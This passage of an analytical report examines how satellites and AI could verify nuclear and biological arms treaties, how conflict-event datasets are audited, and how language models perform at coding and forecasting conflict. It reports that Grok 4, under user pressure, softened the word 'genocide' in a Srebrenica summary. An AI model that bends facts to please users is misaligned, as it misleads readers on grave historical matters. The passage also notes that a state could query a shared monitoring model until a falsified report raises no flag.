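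The count would give an upper limit on the warheads aboard, since some of the reentry vehicles might be decoys. The limit is valid only if the host has removed nothing before the satellite arrives. The inspecting side must therefore name the missile early enough for the host to open the silo and take off the nose cone, but too late for it to remove a warhead as well. Morić and Korda rely on short notice to prevent removal but don't say how short, and it isn't obvious that any interval would work.

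If satellites could count the warheads on a missile, the two sides could agree to more checks than with inspectors, because satellites disturb a base less. If five of 50 missiles carried more warheads than allowed, making 30 checks instead of ten, each on a missile picked at random from all 50, would raise the chance of finding at least one of the five from 65% to 96%. But if the inspected country can remove the extra warheads before each satellite pass, the chance is zero however many checks there are.

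Morić and Korda also suggest assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so that satellites would only have to count launchers. START I used this kind of counting rule, and its totals drifted far from the real number of warheads.

Mobile launchers raise a different problem because they can be moved between bases and counted twice. Morić and Korda would prefer an individual code on each launcher, but they would accept a simple mark for each base, which the crew could remove before a patrol. Suppose Russia declares nine launchers at each of two bases but keeps only nine across both. If satellites photographed the bases on different days, Russia could drive the nine from one to the other and change the marks in between. It might do this to hide launchers elsewhere. Individual codes or same-day images of both bases would make this much harder. New START's inspections could also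 miss mobile launchers, since Russia often had time to move them out before a base was locked down.

Morić and Korda argue that their measures could eventually provide as much transparency as New START, but concede that the chance of detecting a violation would be lower at first. They support the first claim by citing the US State Department's confidence, nearly two years after Russia suspended the treaty, that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The concession seems easier to defend than that claim, because the department could not rule out a small violation.

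### What the algorithms would do

AI has a fairly modest role in replacing inspectors' access. The commercial satellite operator Maxar collects about 80 terabytes of images a day, according to *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024), and people cannot look at all of them. For bombers, Morić and Korda propose an algorithm that would find, classify and count aircraft in radar images, then direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes on their wings. They illustrate the idea with 2020 radar images of the Dyagilevo air base in western Russia.

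AI would also monitor warhead storage sites for traffic. A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records the phase of each echo, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns. If nothing on the ground has moved between two passes, the phases match. A truck that drives over sand disturbs the surface enough to spoil the match, so its tracks show up even after it has gone. An algorithm can compare many pairs of images and alert an analyst to changes.

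Rain and loose vegetation can also spoil the match. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads with compacted sand, which holds a clear track, or laying heavy metal chains across them, which trucks would shift but wind would not. Even then, an alert would show only that a vehicle had driven past, not whether it was a warhead transporter or a snow plough.

Morić and Korda give no error rates for either use. The best-known tests on military sites come from a search for surface-to-air missile sites in about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. In 2017, analysts who had AI pick out candidate sites finished in 42 minutes instead of about 60 hours, with about the same accuracy (roughly 90%). *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) describes a later version that looked for parts of a site, such as launch pads, as well as the whole. This version cut errors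 by more than 85% and still found all 16 known sites, so the remaining errors were false alarms.

Sixteen out of sixteen is a small sample, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. False alarms also multiply over large areas. Suppose an algorithm divides the same region into one-kilometre squares and wrongly flags one in a thousand. It would raise about 90 false alarms along with the 16 real sites, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong. Over all of Russia, it would raise about 17,000 false alarms. An analyst who can dismiss each one in a minute would need about seven weeks, which is tolerable for one survey but not for a daily one.

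Current models would probably do better on the same images. They might do worse against a state that was trying to fool them, since the crews at those Chinese sites had no reason to disguise them from this algorithm. Real images of treaty violations are also scarce. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* offers a partial remedy, which is to build imaginary sites in video-game software and turn them into realistic satellite pictures. Researchers can then depict compliance or cheating at these sites and test whether analysts notice the difference. Good results would still need to be confirmed on real sites.

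### Why the biological weapons ban has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but still has no formal verification mechanism, as Lentzos told UN diplomats in *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025). Its members began negotiating one in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States said it could not agree to any outcome. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recounts that the other members could not continue without the United States because the negotiators worked by consensus.

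The Biological Weapons Convention would be difficult to verify even with inspectors. It allows biological agents for peaceful purposes, such as research and vaccines, in types and quantities that fit the purpose, so there is no simple list of banned objects to count. A company that makes a vaccine against a bacterial disease may grow the bacterium in a steel fermenter, separate it from the broth and freeze-dry the product. A weapons programme could use the same machines in the same way. The differences are in the strain, the amount and what happens to the product afterwards, such as whether someone mills it into particles small enough to inhale.

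Biological weapons have no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that IAEA inspectors look for, because bacteria multiply. A state could destroy its entire stock before a visit and regrow it from one vial, so an account that balanced on the day of the inspection would be little evidence of what the state held a month later.

The members send each other yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. These are declarations of a sort, but nobody has the right to go and check them.

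### President Trump's announcement

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical account in The Trench, reports that Trump spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on biological weapons and that the White House published no plan. Its author is a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years.

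Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave more detail on 15 December at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The US flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help with "implementation, verification, and enforcement". DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that it could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. When someone from an NGO asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked, the panel avoided the question.

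An AI system could compare a state's declarations with other records. For example, a state might report one high-security laboratory, while its scientists' published papers describe work on a dangerous bacterium at a second address and trade records show that the second site has imported large freeze-dryers. An AI model could read millions of such records in many languages and flag the mismatch. The cause might be a hidden weapons programme or a clerk's failure to list a new vaccine plant.

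Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw the announcement as a meaningful opportunity. Lentzos thought that renewed interest in verification, including with AI, gave governments a chance to modernise the convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues more narrowly that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret information under the existing treaty. This is the most convincing version of the argument, because AI would only have to find inconsistencies, which a state can explain without having been accused of making weapons.

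CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) asks whether a shared model could learn from classified information without leaking it, and whether governments would trust outputs that nobody can explain. Both problems would affect even this modest system, but the second seems easier to avoid. If the system lists the report, the paper and the trade record that disagree, other governments can read all three instead of trusting the model's judgement. They could not do this if the important document were secret.

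DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI could also model what biological surveillance can detect and so help a state evade it. A shared system could make this easier, because if every member could query it, a cheating state could test versions of its yearly report until one raised no flag.

### What governments have done since

The United States has submitted very little about the system, and it submitted no working paper on it for the convention's meetings in December 2025. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that when the members' working group met again in August 2026, the only paper at the opening was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. CBW Events' daily reports from that session and the February session record no discussion of a shared AI system.

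Russia endorsed Trump's call and wanted a formal, multilateral process, according to AI Apps' *Russia supports Trump request to prohibit biological weapons*. In a November 2025 policy paper, China called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Neither response amounts to accepting an American AI system.

The working group has mostly argued about the rules that any verification would follow. In February 2026, the United States wanted future talks to focus on the convention's first two articles, which contain the core ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that many delegations resisted, and that some wanted to cover every provision, including the one on peaceful cooperation. In August, the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", and India asked for any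 verification to apply equally to all members. The American position is hard to reconcile with a promise of enforcement.

By the end of that session, the members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. They also agree that a new group should study compliance and verification after the convention's review conference in 2027. But the remaining text includes some of the hardest questions, and a single member can block the whole report. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. The working group's last session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if the group succeeds, the members would not begin discussing verification methods until 2027.

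### When the accused state denies it

If an AI system flags a new missile silo and the government concerned says it is digging a well, a third country can check for itself by buying an image of the same site from another company. The hole will still be there a month later, and under the cooperative scheme the owner would have to open the lid. By then, how the algorithm reached its conclusion no longer matters, because it was used only to decide where to look.

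The third country has to authenticate the image. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) warns that software can now produce pictures that are hard to tell from real ones. For a silo, the simplest defence is a fresh image from an unrelated operator, preferably one in another country. For a launcher that drove away an hour later, the third country can only look for an image from another satellite that happened to pass at the right time, or examine the original file and the operator's records. Radar traces of a truck have the same weakness. Anyone with the stored data can repeat the analysis, but rain may erase the tracks before anyone can take a new image.

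A third country could count the reentry vehicles in an image but could not determine whether any of them carried a nuclear warhead. That would require a radiation detector beside the missile, so an inspector or an instrument would have to be on the base.

If an AI system flagged a vaccine plant as suspicious, a third country could reread the documents the system relied on and might find that it had mistranslated one. If the documents were accurate, the country would still have to find out what the plant was for. A satellite image would show a building with pipes and cooling equipment, which an ordinary vaccine plant also has. A swipe sample might help if it turned up a strain that no vaccine maker would use, but the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to take one.

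Outsiders can sometimes settle such a case by other means. In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues went to the city, interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. AI could now compare illness and wind records much faster. But the team needed Russian permission to collect the evidence, and got it only 13 years after the outbreak. The method also depended on an accident, so it could not have detected a programme that leaked nothing.

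In 2022, Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention held a special meeting that September but did not agree on a conclusion. In November, Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

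## Checking the records that conflict models count

A government that doubts a satellite picture of a missile silo can order another picture, because the silo is still there. Models that analyse conflict mostly use conflict-event records, which describe violence that nobody can observe again, so an auditor can usually check only whether a record matches the reports it came from. Any mistake this check misses carries over into the forecasts that researchers build on the records.

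### From a news report to a record

Two organisations produce the main collections of conflict records. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) is a non-profit that publishes new records every week, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) is a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden. Both employ coders, people who read news stories, human rights reports and local sources and enter the details in a fixed format.

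Suppose a newspaper reports that soldiers and rebels fought near a village on Tuesday and that several people died. The coder enters the date, looks up the village's coordinates, identifies the two sides, chooses an event type and enters a number of deaths. Most of these steps take some judgement. Another village may have the same name, and the report doesn't give an exact death toll. When reports are vague, ACLED has entered 3 deaths by default, or 10 in a war zone. UCDP enters a low, a best and a high estimate.

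ACLED sorts events into battles, violence against civilians, explosions and other remote violence, protests, riots, and strategic developments (such as a group taking territory without a fight). It also sorts armed actors into state forces, rebel groups, political militias and identity militias, according to *Agricultural Windfalls and the Seasonality of Political Violence in Africa* (2022). That study uses ACLED's records of 55,207 attacks on civilians in Africa between 1997 and 2020, about a quarter of all incidents in the period.

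UCDP records an event of organised violence only if it causes at least one death. It covers three types: state-based conflict, with a government on at least one side; non-state conflict, between organised groups; and one-sided violence, in which a government or organised group deliberately kills civilians. The fighting between the two sides, or the attacks on civilians by the government or group, must also have killed at least 25 people in some calendar year. ACLED has no minimum number of deaths and includes violence by unidentified gunmen, which UCDP generally leaves out.

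These rules can produce very different data from the same newspapers, even when coders make no mistakes. Suppose an army and a rebel group fight three times in a year, with 15 deaths in all, and unidentified gunmen kill nine villagers. ACLED would have four events and 24 deaths. UCDP would have three events and 15 deaths if the army and the rebels had passed 25 deaths in another year. Otherwise, it would have nothing.

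Even the country recorded for an event can depend on the dataset's conventions. UCDP records events in Gaza and the West Bank under Israel, as *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) notes, while ACLED lists them under Palestine. A model that counts deaths by country would therefore get a different count for Israel depending on which dataset it used.

### Two death tolls for one war

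The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, shows how much the two collections can differ. For 2022, UCDP's best estimate was more than 100,000 battle deaths in Ethiopia, while ACLED's total was in the thousands. The Ethiopian authorities had cut communications and kept most journalists out, so few reports of individual clashes emerged. ACLED mainly adds up deaths reported for individual events, and prefers conservative figures. UCDP's much higher total probably comes largely from estimates that cover whole offensives.

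Nobody can resolve the difference between the two collections by rereading the same few reports. Models trained separately on each collection would be based on very different accounts of the conflict, although each might fit its own data well.

UCDP's totals can also look more exact than they are. Its best estimate for state-based conflict in Afghanistan in 2021 is 35,787 deaths, but the last digits come from adding up thousands of uncertain entries. UCDP's low and high estimates do not mark the limits of the error either. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) warns against using them that way and draws on experts' judgments of how far the true number might lie from the reported one. The study's estimates still leave out deaths in events that nobody reported. The study also did not measure how consistently different coders would code the same event, and it notes that part of the uncertainty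 may come from differences between the experts.

### What an auditor can go back to

Coding is the easiest part to repeat. UCDP lists the articles behind each event, and ACLED names its sources and adds a short note on what happened. Another coder can find the articles, apply the published rules and check whether the result is the same. This resembles a second laboratory's analysis of a swipe sample, except that the coder is working from someone else's account of the event rather than physical material.

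Several articles may also share one origin. If ten newspapers print the same army press release, an auditor who finds ten matching reports has confirmed only that the coder copied the army's figure correctly. Matching reports are stronger evidence when they come from people who had separate access to the event, such as hospital staff and a local journalist.

Checking the event itself is much harder. Survivors leave, families bury the dead, and the authorities that control the area may be the ones accused. Physical evidence such as a crater or a mass grave sometimes lasts, and investigators can examine it if they are allowed in. Researchers can investigate a few important cases this way, but not tens of thousands of records.

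Unreported events are like missiles in an undeclared warehouse. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many there are by comparing two lists. If a news-based list has 100 killings, a hospital's list has 80 and 40 appear on both, the news list contains half of the hospital's cases. If it contains half of all killings, there were about 200. The calculation assumes that a killing on one list is no more likely than any other killing to be on the second list. But deaths in towns tend to reach both reporters and hospitals, so this assumption often fails, and the true number is then higher than 200.

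### Small AI models as coders

AI could code reports much faster than people. Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested how well it does this in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* They took 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, half involving state forces and half involving other groups. They gave each model ACLED's note on each event and asked it to choose among the six event types.

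Four of the models were general-purpose language models. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, were trained further on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The table shows how often each model chose the same event type as ACLED, and how often it confused battles with attacks on civilians in Cameroon.

| Model | Agreement, Nigeria | Agreement, Cameroon | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians (of 339) | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles (of 362) |
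|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 2 | 1 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 16 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 35 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 14 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 62 | 0 |

Gemma mislabeled 18% of the Cameroonian battles as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite mistake. In Nigeria, it mislabeled 11% of the battles as attacks on civilians. A count based on Gemma's labels would therefore overstate attacks on civilians, and including more events would not correct the error.

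The specialised models did far better, but they were trained on ACLED's labels and scored on how well they reproduced those labels. They were also given notes in which an ACLED coder had already worked out what happened. Raw news reports, with their contradictions and missing names, would be a harder test.

All six models labelled a smaller share of state forces' events than of other groups' events as violence against civilians. The gap reached 36 percentage points for Llama in Nigeria. Most of the difference seems to come from ACLED's own labels, although Muki and Owolabi treat it as bias in favour of the state. AfroConfliBERT disagreed with ACLED on only 28 of the 1,000 Nigerian events and still had a gap of 31 points. Each group had 500 events, so those 28 disagreements could account for less than 6 points of the gap, and ACLED's labels must account for at least 25. The models' outputs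 can't show whether state forces really attacked civilians less often in these events or ACLED's sources described their attacks more favourably.

A fairer comparison uses only events that ACLED labels as violence against civilians. Among these, Mistral recognised attacks by Nigerian state forces 22.5 percentage points less often than attacks by other groups. Llama recognised both equally often. But among events that ACLED labels as something else, Llama was 17.7 points more likely to wrongly label the event as violence against civilians if the actor was a non-state group.

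Muki and Owolabi also made small changes to the wording of the notes. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" changed the label in 21% of cases and "using excessive force" in 19%, compared with 4% after neutral changes. Each figure covers 114 cases, apparently 19 events run through six models. In Cameroon, adding "violating human rights" changed the label in 67% of cases, the largest share, but there were only six cases, probably from a single event. The specialised models' labels changed much less often than those of OLMo and Mistral.

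Some of these changes may be reasonable. A human coder who reads that an attack was unprovoked might also suspect that the victims were civilians. But a government often writes the first account of what its soldiers did, and if a few adjectives can change the label, it can easily influence the data.

Muki and Owolabi chose the four general models, which had only 3 to 7 billion weights, because they were quick and cheap to run. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and would probably follow ACLED's definitions better, so the error rates in the table are a poor guide to how they would perform. A separate test is needed to see whether their answers stay the same when the wording changes, and the same 2,000 events would be a good place to start.

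### One airstrike in two languages

A model that answers from its training data, without a source report, is harder to audit. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in specific airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish–Kurdish conflict.

In the study's first version, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) reported that the model's estimates of deaths were typically 27% lower, give or take 11 points, when the question was in the attacker's language rather than that of the group under attack. This is probably because the model was trained on different accounts of the war in each language. Two governments could therefore question the same model in their own languages and each get a number that favored its own side.

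GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the result needs a new test before anyone applies it to current models. Anyone can run that test, since the two researchers published their query script and data. A simpler precaution for conflict records is to give the model the source report and require it to mark the passage that states the death toll. An auditor can then check the number against the passage, whatever language the report is in.

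Newer chat models can still follow the slant of a request. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) found that user pressure was the main trigger of failures in every model it tested. In one case, a user asked Grok 4, released in 2025, to make a summary of the Srebrenica genocide more neutral. The model changed the title to "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the word "genocide" out of the opening, although international courts have ruled that the killings were genocide. Because this was a writing task, it doesn't provide an error rate for coding conflict records. Even so, an audit should cover the instructions a model received as well as its sources.

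### An outdated record in Minab

The American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 appears to have started with a bad record. The record described a place, so it was much easier to check than a record of an event. The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. According to Amnesty International's analysis in Air Force Times, satellite images show that a wall separated it from the rest of the compound between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the building had its own entrances by early 2016 and that a play area is visible from 2017.

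The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, in a note that never reached the people choosing targets. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

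Accounts of AI's role have changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the analysts who maintained the target lists and argued that AI might well have caught the mistake, since even an internet search turned up the school. Wan and colleagues blamed the Maven Smart System, although in March lawmakers were still asking the Pentagon whether the system had identified the school as a target.

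According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the inquiry later told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some military staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

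The March and September accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. It seems that people left the record out of date, Maven repeated the error in a recommendation, and people then approved it with too little checking. It is still unclear how much difference Maven made, because the same record might have led to the same strike without it. All of this rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, and senior officials reportedly planned to wait until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

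A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, the Associated Press reports in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected the mission's report. The mission's finding fits the outdated-record explanation, since an outdated record could lead planners to target the building without knowing it was a school.

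Rerunning Maven on the same database would probably have produced the same recommendation, but comparing the entry with a recent image would have exposed the problem. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that the US command responsible for the region has since tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence. That could help if the software compares old entries with new images, but its miss rate would also need to be measured.

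Checking a random sample would not be enough for targeting. The Decoder reports roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day. If ten of them had outdated records, a random check of 100 would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a check that found any would usually find only one or two. A few bad records are acceptable in a forecast of violence across a whole country but not in a target list, so somebody has to check every entry.

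The strike would also be a hard case for a conflict coder. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a toll of 156 and the UN mission counted 157. Egypt Independent says Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, or 182 in all, while the Associated Press says state media reported 168 killed in total, most of them children. The two outlets were probably citing the same announcement, which one of them misread. ACLED's rules would class the strike as remote violence because it was carried out with a missile. Under UCDP's rules, the type would depend partly on whether the United States meant to kill civilians or believed it was hitting a military site.

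### Auditing a collection of records

Before checking conflict records, auditors choose and save one version of the data and one version of the coding rules, because ACLED and UCDP revise old records as new information arrives. They also decide what counts as a disagreement. A one-day difference in an event's date may not matter to a yearly forecast, but a change from "battle" to "violence against civilians" probably does.

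They then trace the records in a random sample back to their sources. For each record, they save the original reports and note which ones repeat another. Records whose sources have disappeared stay in the sample but are listed separately. Dropping them would make the collection look better than it is, since old web pages from local outlets are probably the most likely to disappear.

At least two new coders code the sample from the original reports, without seeing the existing labels or each other's. Any AI model being tested gets the same reports and rules. If rival governments have a stake in the result, each could name a coder, and the sample should be drawn randomly by a method neither can influence.

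Next, the auditors compare the coders with each other as well as with the collection. Simple agreement can flatter them when one label is common. Suppose two coders each call 80% of events battles and 20% attacks on civilians. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

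If the coders agree on 84% of events, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, so they achieve half of the possible improvement over chance. Their agreement is also a fair standard for the AI model. If careful people disagree on one event in ten, a model that disagrees with them about as often may code as well as they do.

The last step is to report the disagreements and their direction by region and by actor. The auditors therefore need to draw enough records from each region and each type of actor, then weight the results to get an overall figure. If coders disagree with the collection on 10% of 400 records, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. But if only 40 of those records come from one region and four are in dispute, the rate there could be between about 3% and 24%.

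A model's overall accuracy can hide the errors that rivals care about most. Suppose a collection has 1,000 events, of which 100 are attacks on civilians by the army. A model that labels 40 of those attacks as battles and gets everything else right would be 96% accurate but would miss 40% of the army's attacks on civilians.

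## Testing a warning model on sample cases

Researchers test a warning model by comparing its forecasts with later conflict records. Errors in those records make these tests less reliable, because a forecast that matches a wrong death toll will still score well.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

Researchers usually train a warning model on earlier months and score its forecasts for later ones. Choosing the test months at random would make the task too easy, since a model trained on a country's data from March and May can often infer what happened in April.

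An even better test is to save the forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and score them afterward. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard, but it can take months or years. Most researchers therefore run a back-test, in which they use past events and try to restrict the model to what people knew at the time.

That restriction often fails with language models. One set of questions, all settled by January 2024, included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The question could have been settled that early only if a war had broken out, so a model could answer yes by detecting that it was being back-tested, without any information about Sudan. Search tools also leak answers. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the city's virology institute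 featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with COVID-19.

Once the model has made its forecasts, researchers count the misses and false alarms. If the model gives probabilities, they also check its calibration. For example, violence should follow in about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% chance. A calibrated model can still be useless. If war breaks out in 0.5% of country-months (one country in one month), a model that gives every country a 0.5% chance every month is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show where or when war is more likely.

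Researchers also compare the model with a simple rule, such as predicting that next month will look like this month. This rule is hard to beat because most wars under way this month will still be under way next month.

### VIEWS and CAST

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts battle deaths up to three years ahead. It correctly predicted six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024, according to PRIO (2025). Many of those countries were already at war, so the obvious comparison is with a rule that repeats the previous year's ten, but PRIO's announcement doesn't include one.

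For 2026, VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, where UCDP had recorded 59,600 in 2025. It forecast 4,300 in Sudan, against about 7,200 in 2025. PRIO acknowledges that the forecasts tend to be conservative. The Sudan forecast had more than doubled in a month as security deteriorated, which suggests that it partly reflected violence already under way rather than predicting it.

Iran was not among the ten countries with the highest VIEWS forecasts for 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February. One surprise attack is not enough to judge a model. VIEWS ranks countries by expected deaths, so a country with a small chance of a large war can reasonably rank low. But a single expected death count does not show that chance, which may be what a government most needs to know. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* addressed this by inviting researchers to forecast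 deaths with estimates of uncertainty.

Forecasts for small areas show how much VIEWS relies on the recent past. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares the VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 with what happened. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only 7 squares had that many. Its forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. The paper's own model predicted 8 such squares, but this is one example from researchers promoting a competing model.

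ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts the number of events instead of deaths. ACLED's *CAST methodology* explains that the forecasts cover battles, remote violence and attacks on civilians, by province and country, for the next six four-week periods. ACLED publishes new forecasts every week, along with the accuracy of earlier ones. It sets the high and low estimates for its forecasts by running the model on past periods and measuring its errors, so these estimates are reliable only if future errors resemble past ones.

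ACLED (2025) compared CAST's forecasts for April 2025 with the events it recorded. Among countries and territories with at least 20 violent events, six forecasts were within 5%. The five largest errors were underestimates for Yemen, Palestine and Ukraine and overestimates for Sudan and Syria. For March, ACLED (2025) found that four forecasts were within 5% and that four of the five largest errors were underestimates.

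ACLED's summary excludes countries with fewer than 20 events, so it leaves out cases where CAST expected violence and little occurred. It also ranks errors by number of events, so a miss of a few percent in a large war can rank above a failure to predict the outbreak of a small one.

None of these figures separates new conflicts from continuing ones. Both models rely heavily on data about recent violence, so they are probably much worse at predicting where a new conflict will start. A government using either model for early warning would need a separate score for countries that had been at peace.

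### GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 against a simple formula

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on 22 countries. The models had to predict whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The test covered the latest 40% of the months, from September 2023 to February 2026, and included 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations.

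The main comparison model was logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its eleven inputs described the preceding 30 days, for example the number of deaths and whether the last two weeks had been deadlier than the two before. None of them identified the country.

Nemkova scored each method with F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms:

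F1 = 2 × correct warnings / (all warnings + all escalations)

A perfect forecaster has an F1 score of 1. The counts below follow from the scores Nemkova gives for each group of countries. For GPT-4o, they imply an F1 of 0.336, slightly above the published 0.333.

| Method | Escalations caught (of 132) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78 | 178 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3 | 110 | 346 | 0.374 |
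| GPT-4o | 68 | 205 | 0.333 |
| Always predict escalation | 132 | 528 | 0.333 |
| Predict escalation if deaths are already rising fast | 43 | 106 | 0.306 |

Logistic regression had the best overall score, but about 70% of its warnings were wrong. GPT-4o did no better than a rule that always predicts escalation.

The two language models seem to have based their predictions on countries' reputations. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage relative to their level of violence, including Myanmar and South Sudan. Its F1 score in that group was 0.403, slightly above logistic regression's 0.400, although according to the paper's abstract logistic regression did best in every group. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five escalations that occurred.

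The language models had less information than logistic regression. They were given only the country and the dates, so they had to predict whether deaths would exceed 130% of a number they were not given. In a second version, Nemkova added three monthly event counts, but these were older than the data that logistic regression used and did not include deaths. Both language models' overall scores fell, to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o.

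Better evidence may not have helped much. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama 3.3 detailed conflict statistics and other models' forecasts for 310 cases in five countries. It scored 0.278 when it answered once and 0.379 when it used the most elaborate method of checking its own forecast. About 21% of the cases were escalations, so always predicting escalation would have scored 0.347.

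GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. But testing the newer models on the same 660 cases would not be fair, because their training data may include what happened in those months.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) avoided this problem in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* by testing newer models on the war in the Middle East that began in February 2026, after the models' training ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only the news available at each moment, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check. The models often reasoned well about strategy, and some anticipated escalation before the fighting started. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors.

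These results are encouraging, but all 11 moments come from a war that did break out, so the study cannot measure how often the same models would give false alarms. A better test would have current models forecast whether war will break out in the coming months in many countries, including peaceful ones, and compare their forecasts with those of a simple formula given the same data.

### When most warnings are false

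Even a model that does well on such a test can produce mostly false warnings, because new wars are rare. Suppose it covers 190 countries for a year, or 2,280 country-months, and a war breaks out in 0.5% of them, or about 11. A model that catches 80% of the outbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of the other country-months would give about 9 true warnings and 113 false ones. Only about 7% of its warnings would be right.

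If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of the quiet months, it would give 23 false warnings, and about 29% of all its warnings would be right. For half of its warnings to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 0.4% of the quiet months. A higher threshold for warnings would reduce false warnings but increase misses.

Overall accuracy would not show this either. The model in the example would be correct in 95% of country-months, while a rule that never gave a warning would be correct in 99.5%.

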